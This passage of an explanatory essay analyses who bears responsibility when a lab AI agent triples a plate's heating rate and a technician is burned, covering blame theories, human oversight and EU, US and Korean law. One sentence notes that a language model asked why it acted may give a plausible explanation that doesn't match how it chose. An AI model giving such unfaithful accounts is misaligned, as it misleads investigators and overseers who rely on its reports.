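4. A scientist approves a campaign in which mixtures may reach 60 to 90 °C and warm by 1 to 4 °C per minute. The approval card doesn't show the plate's limit.
5. On the third day, the agent raises the heating rate from 1 to 3 °C per minute to save time. A notice appears, one of 40 that shift, and the technician clicks it away.
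6. The technician opens the door, which stops the robot arm, and reaches in to take a sample. The screen shows that the mixture is at 80 °C. The technician is wearing the gloves that the laboratory supplies for surfaces up to 120 °C, touches the plate and suffers a deep burn.

Heating the mixture faster requires a hotter plate. If the plate must be 35 °C hotter than the mixture to warm it by 1 °C per minute, it must be 105 °C hotter to warm it by 3 °C per minute. With the mixture at 80 °C, the agent's change therefore raised the plate from 115 to 185 °C. A correct driver limit would have held the plate at 120 °C, and the mixture would have warmed at just over 1 °C per minute.

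| Party | What it controlled | The case against it | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model makes choices | The agent tripled the heating rate without considering the plate | The rate was within the approved limits |
| Equipment maker | The plate, cut-out and manual | It shipped the cut-out at a high setting | The manual told buyers to lower it |
| Integrator | The driver and its limit | Its engineer typed 210 | The laboratory accepted the work |
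| Employer | Acceptance tests, gloves and screen notices | It never tested the limit or lowered the cut-out | It relied on a specialist firm |
| Approving scientist | The campaign's limits | They allowed faster heating without asking how hot the plate would get | The card didn't show the plate's limit |
| Technician | Reading the notice and touching the plate | They dismissed the notice | It mentioned only the heating rate, and the gloves were the ones supplied |

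The integrator made the clearest mistake, but people often mistype numbers, and the employer had two easy ways to catch this one. It could have sent the driver a request for 130 °C to see whether it was rejected, or set the cut-out to a lower temperature. The integrator and the employer therefore bear most of the responsibility. The agent's choice was part of the cause, but a person who selected 3 °C per minute from the same approved range would have caused the same burn.

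### When nobody could have predicted it

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Blaming them would then be unfair, but there is nobody else to blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

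The burn doesn't fit this argument well. Nobody predicted that the agent would speed up the heating on the third day, but the scientist had approved rates of up to 4 °C per minute. Anyone who knew the driver's limit could have worked out how hot the plate might get.

The argument is stronger if the limit is correct and the agent slows the stirrer to get a steadier reading. Liquid at the bottom of the flask then overheats, boils suddenly and splashes the technician. Every command was permitted, but nobody had considered this combination. Still, chemists know that poorly stirred liquids can boil suddenly, so a reviewer could have foreseen this kind of accident without predicting when the agent would cause it.

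In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) replies to Matthias that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that there is a problem but divide it into four. Having nobody to blame, for example, is different from having nobody who can explain what happened. In the stirrer case, perhaps no individual deserves blame, but the employer still owes the technician an explanation and has to change the limits.

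A company that uses a system it can't fully predict knows it is taking a risk. That is a good reason to make the company pay for the harm, but it doesn't show that any particular employee did wrong.

### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation.

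One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed, when it was actually stuck open. The technician's screen was similarly misleading because it correctly showed the temperature of the mixture, but the danger was the temperature of the plate.

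An accident form might give the cause as "technician dismissed a notice and touched a hot surface". The technician did both, but the notice showed only that the heating rate had changed to 3 °C per minute. To see the danger, the technician would have had to calculate the plate's temperature and suspect that the driver's limit was wrong.

The scientist could end up in the same position, because giving approval puts their name on record. People could easily treat that approval as acceptance of everything the agent did, including the effects of a number the scientist never saw.

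There is some evidence that people blame a machine less than the person who shares control with it. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants considered hypothetical crashes in which a driver and a car shared control, and they blamed the car less when both made mistakes. Accident investigators have more time and training than survey participants, so they may assign blame more accurately.

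The nearest person is sometimes at fault. If the technician had taken the gloves off because they were uncomfortable, or had turned up the cut-out to finish early, some blame would be fair. Elish warns against blaming people for what they couldn't control, but the idea doesn't measure how much control they had. An investigator still has to find out what the technician could have known, what they were allowed to change, and whether they had time to change it.

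### A system that responds to human reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, developed largely with autonomous weapons in mind. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it, which the paper calls tracking. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others can rightly hold them responsible.

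In the laboratory, people put their hands near the plate, which is a reason to keep it below 120 °C. A correct limit would have made the system respond to that reason, even if the model had no information about hands. With the limit at 210 °C, the system responded to the scientist's wish for speed but not to the technician's need for safety. Tracking therefore failed days before the injury, when the engineer typed the wrong number.

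Tracing also fails, because the accident depended on how the parts of the system interacted and each person understood only a part. The engineer understood the driver but didn't know how people took samples. The scientist understood the chemistry but had never seen the driver's limit. The technician knew how to take samples but little else about the system.

One difficulty is deciding whose reasons count. The scientist wants results by Friday, the employer wants low costs, and the technician wants to avoid burns. The two conditions don't include a ranking of these wishes, so a laboratory has to set its own, for instance by never letting a request for speed override a limit that protects people.

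A laboratory could also satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming a "responsible person" with no real power, which would make that person an official crumple zone for blame. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023) argue in *Meaningful Human Control: Actionable Properties for AI System Development* that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. In this laboratory, the named person would need to see and test the driver's limits and be able to refuse the installation.

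Meaningful human control is the most useful of the three accounts for a laboratory because people can check both of its conditions before an accident. The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone are more useful afterwards, for deciding whom to blame.

### What the record must contain

Assigning responsibility depends on knowing what happened. If nobody kept the right records, the missing evidence alone can create a responsibility gap.

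| Record | What it would settle about the burn |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the driver | Whether the laboratory had tested the software that was running |
| Every limit and every edit, with the old value, new value, time and name | Who set the plate's limit to 210 °C, and when |
| The approval, with an exact copy of the card | Whether the scientist could see the plate's limit |
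| Each command as the agent sent it and as the plate received it | Whether the agent requested a plate temperature or only a heating rate |
| Readings from the mixture and the plate | How hot the plate was when the technician touched it |
| Notices and interventions, with their wording and times | What the technician knew, and who tried to stop the heating |

The edit history matters most here. If the limit was 210 °C when the integrator handed over the equipment, the integrator made the mistake. If it was 120 °C at first and a laboratory employee raised it in the second week, the employer bears much more responsibility. A settings file that contains only the current value is consistent with both cases. A limit can easily be changed outside the approval step, as the Toronto campaign's budget was.

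The computers' clocks also have to match. If the screen's clock runs two minutes fast, the notice may appear to have come after the burn. As with the Duke laboratory's log, nobody should be able to change existing entries.

An investigator could also ask the agent why it raised the heating rate. The answer might be a useful lead, but a language model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it made the choice.

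### European rules for the machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A heating plate with no moving parts isn't machinery under the regulation, but a robot cell built around one generally is. The regulation would therefore generally apply to such a cell if the integrator handed it over in February 2027.

The integrator would then normally be the cell's manufacturer. It has to assess the risks, keep technical documents and sign a declaration that the cell meets the safety requirements, which makes it responsible for compliance. A laboratory that built the cell for its own use would itself be the manufacturer.

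A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine also takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Connecting an agent to an old robot could therefore give a laboratory these duties, but wouldn't always.

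Several of the Machinery Regulation's requirements apply directly to the burn:

- The manufacturer must take steps to eliminate the risk of injury from touching hot parts.
- The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard.
- The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration.
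- Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must tell operators clearly what it is going to do and why.

Designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The rule is sensible because people are bad at watching for rare faults, and it would count against a design that relied on the technician to read 40 notices a shift.

The regulation is strictest when machine learning performs the safety function itself. Annex I lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. An outside body must assess both, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms, but for the machinery this requirement covers only the built-in system.

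The agent in the example wouldn't need this assessment, because it chose a heating rate and the fixed limit was supposed to protect people. The assessment would be needed if the integrator replaced the fixed limit with a model that detected hands and kept learning how hot the plate could safely get. A network that stopped changing after it was trained is harder to classify, because the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving".

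TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that whoever writes a file of limits under the Model Hardware Standard may have written a regulated safety component. That is possible, since the European Union's list of safety components includes software that performs safety functions, but the file would count only if it reached the market separately from the machine. Even then, the mandatory outside assessment for machine learning wouldn't cover a fixed limit such as 120 °C.

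### The AI Act and the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

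*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include monitoring and evaluating workers. Annex III could therefore cover a headset system that an employer uses to rank its staff. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product.

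The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which most of the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In principle, a manufacturer therefore won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

This saves manufacturers from doing similar work twice, but it has two weaknesses. The Machinery Regulation starts about 18 months before the deadline for the new requirements, so a cell installed in February 2027 may not be covered by any duty equivalent to Article 14. The European Union's list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over also omits Article 26. Manufacturers will have to design machines that people can oversee, but the employer's duty to choose a competent overseer will have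 to come from workplace law.

Many laboratory agents may not count as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, AI doesn't perform a safety function if its only purpose is something like automation, convenience or better performance. An agent that speeds up heating fits that description. But the legal definition of a safety component also covers a component whose failure endangers people, and a lawyer could argue that a bad choice of temperature is such a failure.

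Regardless of this classification, organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account employees' training and the setting. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding. They could start by explaining to the technician that faster heating means a hotter plate.

### Who pays the technician

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* give the date as 9 December, but a correction has since moved it a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*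 (2026). The old rules generally still cover a heating plate bought in 2024, even if it burns someone in 2027.

Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* explains that "product" now includes software and AI systems. Inside Privacy notes that manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, so the technician wouldn't have to show that the engineer was careless. The technician would still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, according to Chambers' *Defective by Design*.

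The claim against the integrator is fairly strong, because the cell let the plate exceed its own specification. If the records show that a laboratory employee raised the limit after delivery, the integrator has a good defence. The claim against the model's developer is much weaker, because the model chose a heating rate within the approved range, which is hard to call a defect.

Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. This could help the technician more against the developer than against the integrator, whose mistake is easier to prove because it is a number in a file. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make these presumptions easier to use.

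One of the defences raises Matthias's problem again. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, and a developer might argue this about a model's unexpected behaviour. Countries don't have to allow this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany mostly keeps it, so the same accident could lead to compensation in one country and not in the other.

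Countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August 2026, by Reed Smith's count, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public progress.

Evidence could also disappear before a claim reaches court. The directive lets courts order companies to disclose it, and an injured person generally has three years to start a case. But the Machinery Regulation requires certain data on safety decisions by self-evolving machines to be kept for only one year, and a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. Both rules restrict the data to showing the authorities that the machine complies, so courts may have to decide how this restriction fits with an injured person's right to evidence. A laboratory should copy all its records immediately after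 an accident.

### The employer's duty

Workplace law is the technician's best protection against becoming a crumple zone. The EU's Framework Directive on safety at work (89/391/EEC) makes the employer responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Neither the workers' own duties nor hiring an outside specialist reduces that responsibility. The Work Equipment Directive (2009/104/EC) also requires the employer to have equipment inspected before its first use if its safety depends on how it was installed. The laboratory in the example accepted the cell without testing the plate's limit, so it would struggle to defend itself.

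In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A separate rule requires suitable gloves where there is a risk of burns to the hands. The employer could argue that its gloves suited a 120 °C plate, but an inspector would ask how the employer knew the plate would stay below 120 °C.

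An injured American worker usually gets compensation from the employer's insurance without proving fault, and in return usually can't sue the employer. The worker can still sue other companies, such as the equipment maker or integrator. After Wanda Holbrook's death in Michigan, for example, the lawsuit named Prodomax, the company that built the production line. This arrangement pays people faster, but it can also make a trial focus on the supplier even when the employer made the worse mistake.

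South Korea goes further and holds senior managers personally responsible. Under its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since 2022, an executive who neglects safety duties can go to prison for at least a year if a worker dies. Non-fatal accidents count only if the harm is severe, for example if two people each need at least six months of treatment. A burn to one technician wouldn't qualify, so the ordinary workplace safety law would apply. The act gives executives a strong reason to ask who tested the limits, but if nobody is badly hurt, it treats a near-disaster much like a harmless mistake.

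### Where research laboratories fall outside the rules

The Machinery Regulation excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". This exclusion is narrower than it may first appear:

| Equipment | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| A rig that a doctoral student builds for a three-month experiment | Probably |
| A standard robot arm that a laboratory buys | No, because the maker didn't design it specially for research |
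| A permanent self-driving laboratory that a university builds for itself | Probably not, because its use isn't temporary |
| The company's robot cell in the example | Probably not, for the same reason |

The regulation doesn't define "temporary", and research equipment often stays in use longer than planned. A rig built for three months that is still running after four years would be hard to call temporary. A university that builds a permanent system may also be its manufacturer, with the same duty to assess risks and keep documents as a company that sells robots. Some researchers may not realise this when they connect an AI agent to a robot arm.

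The AI Act excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model that a group trained only to choose the group's own experiments could qualify. A general model such as Claude wouldn't, because people also use it for many other things. This exclusion is separate from the one in the Machinery Regulation, so the AI Act might apply to a laboratory's agent even if the Machinery Regulation doesn't apply to its rig.

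The Product Liability Directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Researchers often share drivers with each other. If the wrong limit came from a driver that another university had posted online, the technician might have no product claim against the people who wrote it. A company that built the same driver into equipment it sold could still be liable.

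Workplace law covers research laboratories much better, but it mainly protects employees. The EU's Framework Directive includes trainees but doesn't automatically cover every student. In the United States, the federal act covers state government employees, including public university staff, only if their state has its own approved safety plan. South Korea has a separate laboratory safety law that also covers students doing research, and requires their institutions to inspect laboratories and insure them.

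If the burned person were a student at an American public university, working on a rig the group had built with a free driver, they might have no product liability claim and no protection under federal workplace law. They might still be able to sue for negligence, but the university's own safety policy might be the only rule requiring anyone to test the plate's limit before the student reached in.
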